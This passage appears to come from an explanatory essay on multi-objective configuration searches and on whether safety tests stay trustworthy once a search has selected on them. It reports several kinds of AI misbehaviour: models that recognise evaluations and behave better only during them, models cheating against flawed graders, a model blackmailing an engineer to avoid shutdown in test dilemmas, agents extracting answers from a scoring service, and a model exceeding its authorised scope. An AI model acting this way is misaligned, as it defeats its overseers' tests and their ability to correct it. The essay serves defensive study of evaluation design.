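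In the study's most striking trade-off, switching from one random forest that predicts reoffending to another lowered unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04 and accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.67. The researchers drew these configurations at random, so the example shows that fair and accurate models existed but doesn't show how easily a search would find them. The search results were also measured on the same validation data that guided the search, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

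### Fairness in face recognition

Dooley and colleagues extended the idea to larger networks. They first trained 29 network designs in 355 runs on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, varying the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model treated as more similar to it than a picture of the same person. Their main fairness measure, rank disparity, is the difference between the average counts for men and women.

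Among models with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. Choosing the most accurate model therefore did little to ensure a fair one.

The researchers then searched 729 variants of the design with the lowest error, together with its training settings, for low error and low disparity. On CelebA's test images, the three designs they found had lower error and lower disparity than every existing design with an error below 10%. The gain was much smaller on VGGFace2, where the new design had lower disparity than the best existing one (0.23 compared with 0.27) but slightly higher error (3.66% compared with 3.56%).

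A standard remedy for bias is to mislabel some training images from the group that the model recognises better. Its effects differed greatly between the new designs. With one design, disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03 while error rose from 3.25% to 5.20%. With another, disparity rose from 2.27 to 5.46 and error from 4.14% to 12.27%. Developers can't assume that a fix for one configuration will work for another.

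The researchers mainly used a Bayesian search and tried NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, for comparison. The Bayesian search produced a design with 96.3% accuracy and a disparity of 0.23, while NSGA-II's design had 86.8% accuracy and a disparity of 0.60. NSGA-II did better on only one of six measures. One design from each method is too little to rank them, but these results give no reason to think that an evolutionary search is needed for this purpose.

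Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, tested gender prediction from faces across 266 combinations of model, loss function and dataset. The same model could favour men on one gender-balanced dataset and women on another, so a search may correct a bias against one gender when the model, in use, is biased against the other. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) searched over data processing, training method and network design together. Its training method made existing networks fairer but, according to the paper, may reduce accuracy.

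### Evolving language models for three goals

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies a Pareto search to a language model's behaviour. It evolves sets of LoRA weights, called adapters, for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. It doesn't search over training settings, so its results are only indirect evidence about configurations.

Each adapter gets three scores. A reward model rates the helpfulness of its answers, the classifier Llama Guard 3 checks whether they are harmless, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA measure honesty. NSGA-II evolves a population of 32 adapters over 50 generations. A separate archive divides the range of possible scores into 1,000 cells and stores a good adapter for each cell the search reaches, so a useful trade-off isn't lost when an adapter drops out of the population.

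The baselines included four gradient methods that train a model on human preferences, such as ORPO. Another baseline, CMA-ES, used a weighted sum of the three scores. Two other evolutionary methods, MOEA/D (which uses the Chebyshev formula) and SMS-EMOA, also handled the three goals separately. Each method had 48 hours of GPU time per run, and the table gives medians over 30 runs. Preference coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method matched human preferences more than 60% of the time.

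| Method | Answer quality (RewardBench) | Safe responses | Preference coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 75.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| CMA-ES, weighted sum | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| MOEA/D | 74.5% | 90.1% | 76.9% |
| SMS-EMOA | 74.8% | 90.7% | 78.2% |
| EvoPref | 75.5% | 91.2% | 82.5% |
| EvoPref, safest adapter | 74.8% | 93.8% | – |

The main gain was in coverage. Safety improved over ORPO by only 1.5 points, or about 7 of the 500 test prompts. Choosing the safest acceptable adapter from the archive raised safety by another 2.6 points and lowered answer quality by 0.7. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, 91.2% of this adapter's responses were safe, compared with 86.4% of ORPO's.

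Keeping varied candidates was important to EvoPref's coverage, which fell from 82.5% to 70.0% without crowding distance and to 71.2% without the archive. The comparison with the weighted sum changed several things at once, so these two parts may explain EvoPref's advantage better than the Pareto ranking does.

Guo and colleagues caution that reward models and Llama Guard are imperfect measures of alignment, and that human evaluation would strengthen their claims. They also used Llama Guard to score the main safety test, so some of the gain there may come from adapters that suit this classifier.

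### What the search costs, and what it can't decide

Measuring fairness adds little computation because the developer can calculate it from the same predictions used to measure accuracy. Testing refusal requires separate prompts and a judge for every candidate. In EvoPref, testing 32 adapters on 256 prompts in each of 50 generations required about 410,000 answers, not counting the honesty questions. A hard safety limit can reduce this work. Under Deb's rules, the accuracy of a configuration that breaks the limit never matters, so the developer can run the safety test first and skip the performance test if the model fails.

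Pareto searches also become less selective as the number of measures grows. In a random population of 100 configurations with unrelated measures, the expected number that no other configuration dominates is about 5 with two measures, 14 with three, 44 with five and 94 with ten. If nearly every configuration is in the first front, selection depends mostly on crowding distance, and the search favours unusual configurations over good ones.

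NSGA-III, a later version, reduces this problem by keeping configurations from evenly spaced regions of the front. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used it to optimise performance and four fairness measures together, and compared the results with NSGA-II searches that optimised performance and one fairness measure at a time. The fronts were almost equal in quality, with a correlation of 0.991, so the search could still handle five measures for small models on tabular data.

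No algorithm can choose the weight, the limit or the point on the front, because these depend on how much harm is acceptable and to whom. Sometimes a law or a price determines the choice. Cruz and colleagues suggest that an organisation might decide how much it would pay to avoid one false positive in a disadvantaged group. Perrone and colleagues argue that people also have to choose the definition of fairness, since common definitions conflict.

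A case study by Robertson and colleagues on law school admissions illustrates such a conflict. An imaginary university and its diversity committee first give equal weight to performance and to equal acceptance rates. They compare two models. One narrows the gap in acceptance rates between Black and White applicants from 23% to 18%, but it also accepts more unqualified Black applicants. If those students struggled, later decisions might treat the whole group as less qualified. The search reveals this conflict, but the two sides have to decide how to resolve it, and they move some weight to treating similar applicants alike.

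### Does this only move the omission?

Adding one safety measure to the search still leaves unmeasured properties largely unprotected, as Lehman's doubts about listing every harm suggest. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) also warns that optimising an extra fairness metric does not by itself produce fair outcomes.

*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Ganesh, 2023) compared 65 models that predicted gender from photographs. Overall accuracy ranged only from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Models selected on several safety-related measures at once still varied widely in properties not used for selection.

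But adding a measure also changes how selection affects the properties that remain unmeasured, and the correlated-response formula can estimate that effect. In the earlier example, accuracy has a correlation of −0.3 with an unmeasured safety property, and keeping the top 20% lowers that property by 2.1 points. Suppose the score now also includes a measured safety property, weighted equally with accuracy after both are put on the same scale, and that its correlation with accuracy is also −0.3.

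| Correlation between measured and unmeasured safety | Correlation of the new score with the unmeasured property | Change in the unmeasured property |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.17 | +1.2 points |
| 0 | −0.25 | −1.8 points |
| −0.5 | −0.68 | −4.7 points |

A related measure can therefore protect properties that nobody tested. The face-recognition designs that Dooley and colleagues selected for equal treatment of men and women were also fairer than existing designs across race and age, on all five fairness measures they tried. But a conflicting measure can do more damage than leaving safety out. In fine-tuned language models, fewer harmful answers often came with more refusals of harmless requests. A search that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect safety score to a model that refuses everything, so a developer who adds refusal to the score should also add a test of harmless requests.

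## Can a safety test be believed after the search has selected on it?

Passing a safety test is usually weaker evidence that a model is safe once a search has selected on that test. How much weaker depends on why unsafe models pass. If they pass by luck, their descendants will mostly fail the test, but if an inherited trait helps them pass, each generation can contain more unsafe models that pass.

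### Selecting with a test and training against it

One argument in alignment research holds that using a test to choose between models damages the test much less than training models to pass it. Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend even when nobody is checking. Only 10% of the ideas produce an aligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

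Out of 100 models trained from randomly chosen ideas, about 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, as Bayes' rule confirms:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The developer can discard every model that fails and keep trying until one passes, which takes between five and six attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth.

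Suppose the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. The argument assumes that a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change in its weights to pass. Gradient descent would then probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model would pass, and a model that passed would still have only the original 10% probability of being aligned.

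The same difference arises when testing strangers to find someone who speaks French. Most people who can translate a sentence on the spot will be French speakers, but if the tester announces the sentence in advance and offers a large prize, most who translate it correctly will have looked it up.

The 50% figure also depends on accepting the first model that passes. A search usually keeps the model with the highest score, which makes rare flaws in the test matter more. Suppose one model in 200 is misaligned in a way that earns a perfect score, and no other model reaches that score. The chance that the first model to pass is aligned falls only slightly, to about 49%. But if a developer trains 1,000 models and keeps the top scorer, that model will almost certainly have a perfect score and therefore be misaligned.

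### When the 50% doesn't hold

The numbers in the example may be too generous. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several tests can make up for this if their errors are independent. With the example's original numbers, a model that passes two independent tests has a 90% chance of being aligned. But tests with similar prompts or the same judge tend to make the same errors, so a second one adds less evidence.

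The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the developer's ideas are either all useless or good enough that 20% of them produce aligned models, with both cases equally likely. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the failures suggest that the ideas are useless, and the chance that the eleventh is aligned is only about 19%. Candidates in a configuration search are especially likely to succeed or fail together because they often share the same data, code and starting model, and differ only in a few settings.

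Critics of the argument also point out that training on a test is sometimes the better choice. They write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

Training on the test tends to lower the ratio in brackets, because more misaligned models pass. It may also raise the odds that a model is aligned before the test, if pushing it towards good answers early in training gives it better habits. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but leaves aligned models only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 57% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from selection alone. If the share rose only to 20%, the chance would be 33%, and selection alone would be better.

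Discarding models is also expensive, and a company that can afford only one or two full training runs can't throw away five. The critics therefore recommend using good tests on trial runs to identify bad training methods, then using the best method for the full run. Configuration searches already work this way when a developer searches with small models and then trains one large model with the winning settings.

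### What the survivors pass on

Evolutionary search also discards models that fail the test, but it makes new models from the configurations that passed. These descendants may inherit alignment, the ability to pass without it, or both. The table shows the probability that a passing descendant is aligned, assuming that aligned models still pass 90% of the time.

| Share of misaligned descendants that pass | If 10% of all descendants are aligned | If 50% of all descendants are aligned |
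|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

The middle column assumes that descendants are aligned no more often than the original models were. If misaligned descendants pass 30% of the time, then out of every 100 models, 9 aligned and 27 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 25% chance of being aligned. If misaligned descendants pass 90% of the time, the test no longer separates the two groups, and the chance falls back to 10%.

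The last column assumes that half of the parents were aligned and that descendants fully inherit their parents' alignment. Selection then works well as long as misaligned descendants keep failing. All of these figures are calculated from assumed rates, not measured in a real search.

The test weakens in this way only if misaligned models differ in how likely they are to pass and their descendants inherit the cause of that difference. Suppose 9 of the 90 misaligned models pass. If each model had the same 10% chance, the nine were lucky, and their misaligned descendants will again pass 10% of the time. But if the nine had a trait that always gets a model through, and the other 81 were certain to fail, then every misaligned survivor has the trait. If their descendants inherit it, the test becomes useless against them after a single generation.

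A search over training settings can select for a trait only if some settings produce it. For example, if a test looks for phrases such as "I cannot", a data mixture with many answers that open this way could produce models that pass more often but still go on to give harmful help. Every model trained on that mixture would share the advantage. A learning rate probably has much less scope to do this. Population-based training has more scope because it copies weights as well as settings. An agent that rewrites training code could go further and add training material that resembles the test.

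Such a trait can evolve without any understanding of the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an experiment on computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To stop the programs from evolving to replicate faster, the experimenter tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

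The experimenter then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some programs evolved to use their faster method only part of the time, at random, so a portion of them passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards. The experiment shows that repeated selection can favour a response to the test itself, although the programs were far simpler than language models and evolved for many more generations than would be practical in a search over training settings.

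### A simulation of selection on alignment tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated what happens when developers repeatedly select models with an alignment test. Each simulated model is a list of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is the good or harm it does, and an alignment signal, which is its effect on the test result. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but looks good on the test. A model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and models with higher scores tend to leave more copies. True value has no direct effect on survival.

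The correlation between true value and signal, ρ, mattered most. If both follow a joint bell curve, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. The share of deceptive beliefs ended at an average of 35% over 50 runs with no correlation, and at zero with a perfect correlation. Changing the selection pressure made little difference to the final share in this version, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

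Those runs had no mutation, so selection could only choose among the starting models. A later version added mutation and drew beliefs from three groups, one of which was harmful but did as well on the test as the beneficial group. Under strong selection, the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without, but mutation did not make the models better. With mutation, their average true value was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection.

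Eicher then tried to repair the test. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when it was the only change. Gradually strengthening the link between signal and true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points, raised true value, and left test scores about the same. Eicher didn't try the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

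The results depend heavily on how Eicher set up the simulation. Beliefs act separately, their values are fixed at the start in most versions, and the harmful group scores well on the test by design. Eicher did not train any real models. The simulation shows how selection on an imperfect test could spread harmful traits, but developers can't use it to predict how quickly this would happen in a search over training settings.

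### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could pass almost any version of that test. Language models often recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness in its Claude Mythos 5 model as significant and said the model did not always put this awareness into words. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

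Anthropic used tools to read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how treating the situation as a test changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit results.

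Small experiments suggest that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which Claude models often cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, although it almost never cheated in most of the tests designed to tempt it.

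The effect doesn't always make models look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured.

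None of this evidence shows that selection made models better at recognising tests, since more capable models may recognise them more often anyway. But the two Fable models reacted very differently to the same line. If training settings can cause such differences, a search that selects on a recognisable test would favour the models that change their behaviour most when they recognise it, because they would look safest.

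### Scores that vary for ordinary reasons

A selected safety score can also mislead by chance, even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes giving the same model the same 440 harmful requests five times, with some randomness in its word choice, as is usual for chatbots. The results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky round could change a researcher's conclusion. They generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one case, a fine-tuned model criticised the user for a racist request in one answer and complied in another.

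A search that picks the best of many such scores is also subject to the winner's curse. If 100 models would all answer 5% of harmful requests in the long run, and the developer tests each on 500 requests, the lowest measured rate would typically be just under 3%. The researchers recommend repeating measurements despite the cost, and testing models at every randomness setting that users can choose.

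Repeating a test can't reveal weaknesses that the test doesn't cover. *When Skills Meet Safety* found that merged models' results on a fixed list of harmful prompts did not predict how well the models held up against attackers who adapt their prompts. Among models that looked equally safe on the list, some stayed robust under attack and others were much easier to break, so a search that selects on the list can't distinguish between them.

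### Training on cases like the test

An experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compared a safety test that resembled the training data with separate audits. It involved training rather than selection, so it bears only indirectly on configuration searches. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers that avoided the harmful action.

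| Training data | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Answers that avoid the harmful action | 15% |
| Answers that also explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same kind of answers, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate in the test was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

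Another dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice reduced harmful actions on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas did. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The original test alone could not have shown which dataset had improved the model more broadly.

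A search over a dozen settings has far fewer ways to fit a test than a training run that adjusts billions of weights. However, the choice of safety data could be one of those settings. A search scored only on the dilemmas would have rated the two datasets about equally and might have chosen either. Kutasov and colleagues were in effect searching by hand when they tried many versions of their datasets and compared the results on the same test. They needed other measures to tell whether the top-scoring versions were really better.

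### Keeping some tests out of the search

These results support dividing safety tests into two groups before a search begins. The first group is for selection, and the search can use those tests as often as it needs to. The second group is for held-out audits, which no training or selection step may use and which the developer runs only on the finalists.

Randomly splitting one set of prompts between the selection test and the audit is not enough, because the audit would detect a lucky score but not an inherited trait that suits that kind of prompt. If the selection test uses fixed prompts and a program that looks for certain phrases, the audit could use adaptive attacks and a different judge. It could also test how the model acts when given tools, since models that refuse in conversation may still act harmfully.

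OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial version of this approach. OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreak prompts, and half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that supplied no training data. Another test used attackers that adapted over several turns and were quite different from those in training. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test, which is stronger evidence than an improvement against familiar attackers would be.

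A test is harder to interpret when its relation to training is unclear. OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test drew on an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that had already led OpenAI to tighten its controls on training and evaluation. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the incident. It also added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

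Developers should also count how often they use each audit, because a pass after repeated failures is weaker evidence of alignment. If the winning model fails, they will usually change something and try again. In the earlier example with two equally likely cases, the chance of alignment was 50% after a pass on the first attempt, but only 19% after a pass that followed ten failures. If developers also use what they learned from each failure, the audit is turning into a selection test, and a pass may be even weaker evidence.

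The count of audit uses should include informal ones, such as an engineer adjusting the safety data after seeing audit results. Developers can limit what each use reveals by setting the pass mark in advance and reporting only whether the model passed. If AI agents run the search, they should have no access to the audit. The agents that Wen and colleagues studied could extract an answer from a scoring service with a single extra submission. Once an audit has guided several rounds of changes, developers can move it to the selection tests and build a new one.

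A test kept out of the score can't guide the search towards safer models, so some researchers would train on many strong and varied tests, even if this left weaker ones for auditing. Others reply that without a held-out measure, nobody could tell whether training had removed bad behaviour or only hidden it from the tests. For a configuration search, at least one held-out audit seems worthwhile, because auditing a few finalists takes little computing compared with training and scoring hundreds of candidates.

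An audit can lose value even if no search uses it. Some researchers suggest using a model's written reasoning as an audit, as long as developers never train on it. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Developers therefore need to check from time to time that an audit still catches models with known defects.

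A similar check could measure how quickly selection weakens a test. Researchers could give some of the starting configurations a known defect, such as training data that teaches harmful answers to certain requests. They would then run the search with one safety test in the score, and record in every generation what share of the defective models passed that test and what share passed the held-out audits. If the pass rate on the selection test rose while most defective models still failed the audits, the search would be favoring models that pass the test despite the defect. If the pass rate on the selection test stayed level, defective models would mostly be passing by luck, and the test would still be useful.
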